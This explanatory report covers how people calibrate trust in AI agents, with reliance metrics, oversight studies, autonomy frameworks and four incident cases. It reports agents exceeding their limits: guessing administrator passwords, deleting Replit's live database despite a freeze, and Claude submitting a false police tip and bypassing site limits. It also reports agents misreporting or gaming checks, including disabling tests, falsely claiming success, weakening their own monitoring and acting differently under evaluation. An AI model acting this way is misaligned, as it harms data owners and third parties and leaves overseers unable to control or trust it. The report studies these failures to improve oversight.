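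Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the automation's ability changes, and specificity is whether the person trusts particular functions or the system as a whole. Suppose the refund agent is right in 98% of lost-parcel cases and 70% of damage claims, and handles equal numbers of each. A clerk who expects 84% accuracy for both has the correct average, but will check too many lost parcels and too few damage claims.

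### How to measure reliance

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 pieces of an agent's work, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepted | 76 | 12 |
| Reviewer rejected | 4 | 8 |

Over-reliance = wrong work accepted ÷ all wrong work = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

Under-reliance = right work rejected ÷ all right work = 4 ÷ 80 = 5%

The reviewer accepted 88% of the work, but we can't work out either error rate from that figure. Someone who approved 88% of the work at random would have the same acceptance rate, with 88% over-reliance and 12% under-reliance. The acceptance rate can also change while the reviewer's error rates stay the same. If the agent improves until 95 of 100 pieces are right, the same reviewer will accept about 93%. We therefore can't tell from the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests how careful its users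 were.

The reviewer in the table made the correct decision 84 times. Accepting everything would have been correct 80 times, so checking was only slightly better than not checking, unless the eight mistakes the reviewer caught were serious.

To calculate these rates reliably, a business needs an independent check of the agent's work and enough mistakes to count. With only 20 mistakes, an observed over-reliance rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 39% to 78%. The better the agent, the longer it takes to collect enough mistakes. A business could speed this up by inserting known errors into the queue, although staff who notice them might become more careful than usual.

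### Plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether closer supervision helps people judge an agent. The study involved 248 people and an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each person worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. People were in one of four groups, which differed in whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they could approve or change each action.

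Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and then the execution, to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that deserved the top quality rating or distrusted one that didn't. The average score was 0.50 and barely differed between the four groups.

Three of the six original plans had flaws, so a person who trusted every plan would also score 0.50. Most people came close to doing this. In the group that could not change anything, people trusted the flawed plans about 86% of the time and the good plans about 87%, so they evidently could not tell the two apart.

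The score for plans is an imperfect measure, because a flawed plan can still work and a good one can fail. In the group without any control, the flawed credit card plan produced a correct result 78% of the time. The plan for the trip to Japan was top-rated but succeeded only 6% of the time, because the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary. The score for execution avoids this problem by comparing trust with the actual result. It averaged 0.64, and involving users didn't improve it either.

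Involving people did change the quality of the work. People who could edit plans slightly improved a flawed one for exchanging currency, but worsened plans that were already good. Letting people control each action raised the success rate for the Japan trip to about 23%. Today's agents make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but there is no obvious reason to think the remaining mistakes are easier for people to spot.

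### Does experience help?

He et al. found that people with more experience with automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its execution was slightly less well calibrated (a correlation of −0.20). The relationship is weak and may have other causes, but it is evidence against the assumption that people learn when to trust agents simply by using them.

Experts can also misjudge whether AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The table applies the trial's percentages to a task that would take an hour without AI.

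| | Effect of allowing AI | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less time | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less time | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more time | 71 minutes |

In the trial, AI slowed the developers down (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but even after finishing the work they believed it had saved them time. The trial measured their judgment of AI's overall value, not whether they accepted its mistakes, and it used tools from early 2025.

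AI probably no longer slows developers down. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the effect.

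The second trial doesn't show whether developers have become better at judging the effect. In a later survey by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold increase in speed, which would mean 67% less time per task. That is a much larger saving than either group had in the trial, but the survey covered different people and later tools. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgment. If so, learning about past errors may improve people's judgment more than further use of the tools does, though nobody measured how much the staff gained.

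Experienced Claude Code users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent. This may be a sign that people learn when to rely on agents, but the records don't show which interruptions were justified.

### Does more information help?

An approval request can look harmless even when the action isn't. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the person approving the request can't see the problem without knowing where the data came from.

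*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on requests of this kind. The study assigned 20 people to each screen, and each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved (over-reliance) | Harmless requests rejected (under-reliance) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
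| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect of the steps stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

People with more information over-relied on agents much less and under-relied slightly more. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. Stating the combined effect seems to work better than showing the full log, but after statistical adjustment the difference could be anything from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. It made no difference for violations that depended on a connection across several steps, where people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

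Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, a far higher share than in normal use. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people made errors at the same rates, people using the best screen would stop about three more harmful actions than people using the simplest one. They would also reject nearly 60 more harmless requests and take almost five hours longer. The best screen might therefore be worth using for bank transfers but not for renaming files.

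*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in a smaller set of experiments that more helpful information can raise people's confidence without raising their accuracy. It reports three studies, each with 12 people and an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people saw a long record of the agent's actions. When the task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

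The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

With 12 people, the third study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The two sets of results are compatible if the kind of information matters more than the amount. Hossain and colleagues showed people what an action would do and what the user had prohibited. A description of how the agent worked can be sensible throughout and still end in the wrong answer, as the plans in the earlier experiment did.

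### Does forced approval help?

A person who must approve every action has at least a chance to stop each mistake. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this arrangement with two others. In the trial, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

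| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| An AI model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The person sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

Asking people to approve every action blocked the most unrequested actions, but people still approved 40% of them. Letting the model choose which actions to refer to people worked almost as well with eight fewer requests, because the model referred all seven unrequested actions. If it had missed any, people would have had no chance to object to those.

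The rules performed worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Yan's data don't establish why. This comparison is also less reliable than the other, because Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after the initial random assignment. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor indicator of whether they are stopping unrequested actions.

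Some approvals of unrequested actions were reasonable. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers their approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to 32%.

A session of about 11 minutes also can't reproduce months of approving requests at work. People pay less attention when requests are frequent, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Uninformative requests contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Because the reports cover only cases where something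 went wrong, they can't show how often fatigue causes harm.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A person who sees dozens of these a day has too little information and time to judge each one well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

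Requiring people to approve an agent's actions can reduce over-reliance when requests are few and people can see the consequences. More requests could easily make people less careful with each one.

### Can agents predict their own success?

People could check much less if an agent reliably warned them when its work was likely to be wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

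| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Lowering every estimate could correct for this optimism, but it wouldn't help a business decide which work to check, because the estimates were nearly as high for failures as for successes. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the reviewing agent rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

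Estimates made before the work began were slightly better, at 53% to 64%, although the differences were too small to be sure of. Seeing a plausible solution may have reassured the reviewing agent, much as a plausible plan reassures people. Estimates made during the work weren't much use either, because the agents often became less confident as they went on, about equally whether they were going to succeed or fail.

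Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped. It rated 45% of failures at least 70% likely to be correct, down from 72% without the instruction, while the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. With the other two models, it seemed to lower them more for failures than for successes, which is what a business would need.

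Later studies also found overconfidence, though its size varies a lot:

- In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances before starting command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 was 13 to 15 percentage points too optimistic, and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, about 40 points.
- In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged how much of a task they had completed so far. They overestimated more as the work went on, by 11 to 22 points in the later stages.
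- In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on average, but less so when they had more information.

Agents can be optimistic about some things and pessimistic about others, such as their own speed. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three models to forecast how long 222 tasks would take them, and most of each model's forecasts were too long (83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1). A business would therefore need to check each kind of forecast separately.

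Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched the outcome of a text-based household task. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence would help a business decide which jobs to give it, but not which finished jobs to accept.

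### Do agents ask for help at the right time?

An agent can err by guessing when it should ask, or by asking so often that it wears people out. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measure both errors in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each. For example, the agent might have to find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. It can get a missing fact only by asking a simulated person the right question.

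Recall is the share of missing facts that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. The researchers combine the two:

Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that finds 80% of the missing facts by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores just 14.5%.

When given all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to ask for them, it solved 39%. Its questions covered 61% of the missing facts, and 54% of the questions were relevant. Every missing fact was essential, so finding most of them wasn't enough to solve a task. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% with all the facts to 9% when it had to ask.

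Newer models do much better. On the December 2026 leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.6. These appear to be shares of tasks solved. Some of the improvement since the original study may come from changes to the test, because Opus 4.6 solved only 24% of all tasks in that study. Agents are also told during the test that a knowledgeable person is available, which may make them more likely to ask.

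Agents asked clarifying questions far less often in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests them on computer tasks for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. Only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked one in more than 5% of tasks that involved finding information. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

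An agent should also ask for help when it can't continue. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models solvable programming tasks and then introduced obstacles, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agent found enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, usually within about eight steps. It still used its whole budget, typically 80 steps, in about a third of them. Some agents tried to guess administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

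Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that used up the budget from 34% to 7%. The share of runs with unsafe requests after the evidence was clear fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. This suggests that agents often persist because the scaffold gives them no acceptable way to stop. The tool also led to a few unnecessary requests for help, and one smaller model rarely used it.

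When agents asked for help, they almost always named the obstacle, but in 36% of requests they only partly described their progress and testing. The person who takes over such a job may have to check work the agent has already done.

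## Cases where claimed or granted autonomy exceeded ability

Two companies, Presto Automation and Nate, told investors, or allegedly told them, that software did work that people were mostly doing by hand. In two other cases, at the software company Replit and at Anthropic, an agent with access to live systems used that access in ways nobody wanted.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto told investors that Presto Voice, its system for taking spoken orders at fast-food drive-throughs, eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto's own version of the system relied heavily on people (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

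| Version of Presto Voice | What Presto claimed | Orders that a person entered |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's technology, from November 2021 | 95% to 99% "automated order completion" | Unknown |
| Presto's own technology, from September 2022 | "Non-intervention" rate above 95% | 100% |
| A more advanced version, on trial from June 2023 | Over 95% without any human intervention | About 70% |

The claim in the last row dates from August 2023 and covered Presto Voice in general, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* The first row has no actual figure because Presto took the supplier's numbers without checking them and didn't know in detail how much human help the supplier's technology needed.

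In the original version of Presto's system, software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software read the confirmation back to the customer. The system couldn't process an order without that worker.

Presto's high automation rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Even by that definition, its own technology averaged 85% in December 2023 and reached 95% only at some restaurants. At a typical restaurant using the original version, staff would have stayed out of 85 of every 100 orders, while workers abroad entered all 100. Counting those workers too would lower the automation rate from 85% to zero.

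One Presto executive warned colleagues in October 2022 that customers would take "automation rate" to mean that nobody was supervising. Another objected in January 2023 that investors were hearing about accuracy above 95% when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

Investors put about $55.5 million into a share offering tied to Presto's merger in September 2022, and another $9.5 million into Presto in May 2023. An analyst covering the stock had understood the rates to exclude all human help, not just help from restaurant staff. The SEC's order contains no estimate of what investors lost. It required Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine, and the SEC took the company's poor financial condition into account. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, also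 describes the settlement as non-monetary.

### Nate's automation rate

Nate promised that its shopping app would complete the checkout on any online shop after a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app could do this "without human intervention", except in certain "edge cases" where the AI failed. Saniger doesn't appear to have given a percentage, but his claim implies an automation rate close to 100%. The actual rate was "effectively zero percent", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*.

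Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Nate had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology never completed purchases consistently. In autumn 2021, before the holiday season, Saniger had engineers build simpler bots to handle some of the orders, although he had previously told people that Nate didn't use bots.

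Nate measured its automation rate on an internal dashboard, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and described the data as a trade secret. Investors asked about automation before they invested, and Saniger repeatedly assured them that the app was automated.

Nate raised about $42 million, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025). This is the amount investors put in, not their losses. The public had some warning in 2022, when The Information reported that Nate used human labour instead of AI (Fortune, 2025).

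In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC filed a parallel civil case. The charges were unproven when announced, so Nate's figures are less certain than Presto's.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit's coding agent builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr has published an account of the incident.

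Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction in capital letters 11 times, but the agent kept making changes. Replit's system did not enforce the freeze, which existed only as text in a prompt.

The agent also had more access than Lemkin realised. Developers normally work on a test database so mistakes don't affect customers. Replit used the same database for testing and the live app, and SaaStr says it never suspected this. When some of the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands on the live data.

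It then falsely reported that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin eventually got the data back. The false report could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have stopped looking for a backup.

The known consequences were several days of disruption and a refund. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV, and promised an investigation. Replit began separating test databases from live ones, made it easier to restore earlier versions and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, so further work on an app doesn't directly modify live data. SaaStr considered the separation a real improvement, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

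### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The actions described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) include submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on access to data.

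Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude submitted a form there suggesting it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

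Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police hadn't known about it until then.

By giving Claude live access to the open web and letting it choose its own tasks, Anthropic relied on it to recognise which actions would affect real people. Nobody had claimed that Claude could safely do anything it liked there. The police and other site owners bore the consequences of the test, though they hadn't agreed to take part.

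Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. In those cases Claude had the technical skill to find a way around, where a less capable agent might have failed, but it lacked the judgment to stop. A high score on a test of finished tasks wouldn't reveal that flaw.

Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the episodes prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

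### Checks that would have exposed the gaps

No single measure would have worked in all four cases:

| Check beforehand | Presto | Nate | Replit | Claude on websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's interventions per task | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Audit a random sample of logs | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Only after a first incident |
| Test the real permission settings | No | No | Yes | Partly |

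A small audit would have been enough to show that Presto and Nate overstated their automation. Suppose an investor picks 20 orders at random and checks whether a person entered each one. If 95% were automatic, the investor should find about one that a person entered, and the chance of finding five or more would be about 1 in 400. With Presto's trial version, the investor would expect to find about 14, and with the original version, all 20.

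To check Nate's claim that its purchases were automated, an investor would have to choose the orders and see the records of every worker involved, including contractors abroad. A demonstration wouldn't help, because Nate's contractors imitated automatic purchases. Payroll records might help, since a company that automates nearly every purchase shouldn't need hundreds of people to make purchases.

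Intervention counts can also understate what the software can do. Lefevre, who became Presto's chief executive after the company made its misleading statements, argued that human workers stepped in too often, which held back the AI's efficiency, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. This is a reasonable point about the trial version. If workers took over 70 of 100 orders but the AI would have got 30 of those right, it could have handled 60 alone, not 30. Presto could have tested this by letting the AI finish a random sample of orders while a worker watched and the customer confirmed the result. The argument doesn't apply to the original version, which couldn't finish any orders alone.

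Counting interventions would have made the Replit project look more closely supervised than it was, because Lemkin spent more than 100 hours working with the agent and gave it constant instructions. In a few minutes, he could have run a better test by asking the agent to add a dummy record to what seemed to be the test database, then looking for the record in the live app. Finding it there would have shown that the agent could change, and probably delete, real data.

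The freeze also needed a test. Lemkin could have asked the agent to change an unimportant file during a freeze and checked whether anything blocked it. If some of the agent's forbidden changes came before the deletion, the logs may also have contained a warning.

Anthropic could have run the same web tasks on copies of pages with dummy forms and counted how often Claude submitted one it shouldn't have. But agents may act differently in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Naming the right purpose shifted its results substantially, and naming a wrong one shifted them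 in the opposite direction.

The models in that study behaved better in real use than in tests, but a company can't count on this for its own agent. It is safer to check what the scaffold and network allow, because the result doesn't depend on how the model interprets the test. For example, an engineer can check whether a form will go through by submitting one on a page the company owns.

In separate incidents at Anthropic, the prompt in some cybersecurity evaluations described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Trying to open an outside web page from the test environment before the first run would have revealed the error. This kind of check can show which websites an agent can reach, but not every flaw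 the agent might find on them.

### How common are inflated claims?

Lawyers and regulators use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about a product's AI. Prosecutions show that it happens but not how often, because authorities investigate companies they already suspect. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose vendors at random and compare their claims with their logs. Buyers can't easily check claims from public information, since most of the agents in the AI Agent Index had no published results from internal safety tests.

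There is better evidence on how often agents exaggerate their own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to look for such exaggeration in coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset and from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user it had converted the tests.

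Zhang counted a case as severe if it was both blatant and persistent, or if it had significant consequences. By that standard, agents oversold their success in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86. In a separate count, they weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions. If severe overselling were equally likely in every session, a developer would have about an even chance of encountering it at least once in 40 sessions.

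The rate varies a lot between settings, and was only 0.1% in Transluce's own 3,627 sessions. The developers, tasks and models differed, so Zhang's results don't show why the rate varies. They also don't measure how often vendors mislead customers, but they are a good reason not to calculate an automation rate from an agent's own reports of success. An agent that marks unfinished jobs as done would raise a vendor's published automation rate even if everyone at the company were honest.

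### What case reports leave out

We can't calculate failure rates from the four cases because we don't know how many times each system was used. Suppose two coding agents each delete one customer's database, but one has run 1,000 sessions and the other 10 million. The two news stories might look the same, although the first agent's failure rate is 10,000 times higher. The accounts of the Replit deletion don't include the number of sessions in which the agent had similar access and did no harm.

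Companies occasionally publish figures that allow a rough estimate of how often incidents occur. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents in which it had reached the open internet, according to Fortune (2026). That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. Its later scan of about 481 million transcripts is harder to turn into a rate because the main result is a count of models (four) rather than runs, and the rate should include only transcripts in which the model had some way to reach the internet.

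Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported. A deleted database makes the news, but a refund agent that underpays thousands of customers by $5 each may never make it, even if those customers lose more in total. Companies that search their logs and publish the results will seem to have more incidents than those that never look. Anthropic's disclosures are therefore poor evidence that Claude misbehaves more than other companies' models.

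Collections of cases can get basic facts wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI-generated text, reports permanent data loss, but Lemkin recovered the records. Anyone who used the entry to estimate the harm from agent failures would wrongly count them as destroyed.

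## How much autonomy to grant on a given record

A company that has tested its agent, added up the costs and checked its reviewers still has to decide how much autonomy to give the agent. Researchers have proposed several rules for basing that decision on such measurements. Most of these rules are clearer about which questions to ask than about how much evidence is enough.

### Capability as a ceiling

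In their July 2026 framework, Zheng and colleagues rate each agent separately on what it can do (the C levels) and what the company lets it do (the A levels).

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) | What people do at this permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns a result when called | Carry out one small task when called | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommend, but not act | Decide and act |
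| 3 | Plans and uses tools on a task someone has defined | Run multi-step tasks if people approve the actions, can reverse them or have another safeguard | Supervise |
| 4 | Completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, even through irreversible actions | Set goals and limits, and handle exceptions |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors itself and adapts | Make and carry out decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

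An agent's capability limits how much autonomy it can be given, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. Reviewers choose a lower level if the maximum is too risky, and the company must redesign the system if even A1 is too risky.

One of ExxonMobil's agents maintains a data platform for drilling sensors. When someone asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, one part locates the gaps, another reads logs to find the cause, and a third starts a "backfill" job to restore the missing data. Each part alone is at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because the parts together can take a goal, plan the job and complete it. ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because a bad backfill job could corrupt other data or lower its quality without anyone noticing.

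Most of that risk comes from backfilling. Finding gaps and reading logs changes nothing, so the agent could do both unsupervised while a person approves each backfill. Zheng and colleagues also justify A3 on the grounds that people can check the results and reverse the repairs. But being able to reverse a repair helps only if someone does check and notices the mistake.

Another ExxonMobil agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is at C3 but has only A2, so it advises and never acts. Engineers have no independent source to check its conclusions against, and they can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is in the well.

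The ceiling can be too strict for simple agents. An agent that only sorts email might be at C2, so under the table it couldn't move messages overnight, although little could go wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system can have more freedom within a tightly limited scope. The framework also leaves the main question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk questionnaire. Neither example comes with a success rate or a cost, so another company couldn't use them to set its own limit.

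### Weighing money, risk and attention

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, treats autonomy as something a company pays for from three budgets: money, risk and human attention. The best plan is the one with the highest score:

Score(p) = E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

- **p** is a possible plan, including the model, the tools and the amount of human review.
- **E[V(p)]** is the expected value of the work that is good enough to use.
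- **C(p)** is the cost of the model, tools and computing.
- **E[L(p)]** is the expected loss from failures.
- **H(p)** is the human attention the plan needs, for example in minutes.
- **λ, μ and ν** are weights that the company chooses for money, risk and attention.

A plan that breaks a mandatory security rule is out, whatever its score.

Bhati doesn't give a worked example, so this one uses the bug-fixing agent from earlier. Suppose it gets 90% of fixes right, each good fix is worth $100, and the model costs $4 per attempt. Under "ask to merge", an engineer spends 10 minutes on each change, catches 70% of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. A bad change that reaches the product costs $1,000 on average. With all amounts in dollars, λ and μ are 1, and ν is $2 per minute.

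| Per attempt | Ask to merge | Never ask |
|---|---|---|
| Value of good fixes | $90 | $90 |
| Model cost | −$4 | −$4 |
| Expected loss | 3% × $1,000 = −$30 | 10% × $1,000 = −$100 |
| Engineer's attention | 10 × $2 = −$20 | $0 |
| Score | $36 | −$14 |

The firm should keep the review. If a bad change cost only $150, "never ask" would be the better setting, at $71 against $61.50. The two settings break even when a bad change costs about $286, because the $20 review then prevents $20 of expected loss.

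The choice also depends on the weights, so two sensible firms with the same agent and the same test results could choose different settings. A firm especially averse to failures might set μ to 2, counting each dollar of loss twice. If each failure costs $150, "ask to merge" would then come out ahead, $57 to $56.

A score per attempt can also hide a shortage of reviewers. If the agent proposes 60 changes a day, reviewing them all takes 10 hours. An engineer with four hours for review can check only 24 of them and should pick the ones where a mistake would do the most harm, such as changes to payment code. Bhati similarly recommends much lighter checks for a low-risk change to documentation than for a high-risk change.

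The result also depends heavily on the engineer catching 70% of bad changes. If the engineer caught only 20%, review would prevent $20 in expected losses per attempt when a failure costs $1,000, and the two settings would cost the same.

### When an approval counts

The September 2026 working draft by Hsu and colleagues bases a financial agent's level partly on how its reviewers behave. The draft has five tiers, from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2 a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

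To claim T2, a bank needs evidence in its logs that people take time over requests, edit some and reject others. An approval button in the software isn't enough. If people approve by reflex, the agent is at T3, whatever the settings are. A bank that allows only T2 agents to handle payments could therefore break its own policy without changing any software.

Logs alone don't show how carefully a clerk reviews an agent's work, because a clerk who approves almost everything may be careless or may have a very good agent. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with planted errors, which the software blocks before they take effect. A clerk who catches 18 of 20 planted errors is reviewing the work, but one who catches only four is mostly approving it without checking.

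They don't give a minimum approval time or catch rate, and they acknowledge that any thresholds need testing in the field. Staff who know about a time threshold could wait a few seconds before clicking, so the catch rate on planted errors seems more trustworthy than approval time.

Moving such an agent to T3 may even be too generous. A true T3 agent stops when it is uncertain, but an agent built for T2 may have only the approval step to stop it. If its reviewer approves everything, nobody is checking for difficult cases. Hsu and colleagues have a separate status, U, for agents without a defined fallback, which might describe this agent better. They also point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested way to stop safely can be less risky than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

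The tier is part of a longer "Agent Reliability Profile", which also covers where the agent works, what it may do and what controls apply to it. A failure on a critical safety condition blocks the profile, however good the agent's average results are. In the draft's two examples, a profile expires after one month or upon a material change, such as a new model, whichever comes first.

### Who would certify an agent?

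Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", each stating the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A third party would issue them, which could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

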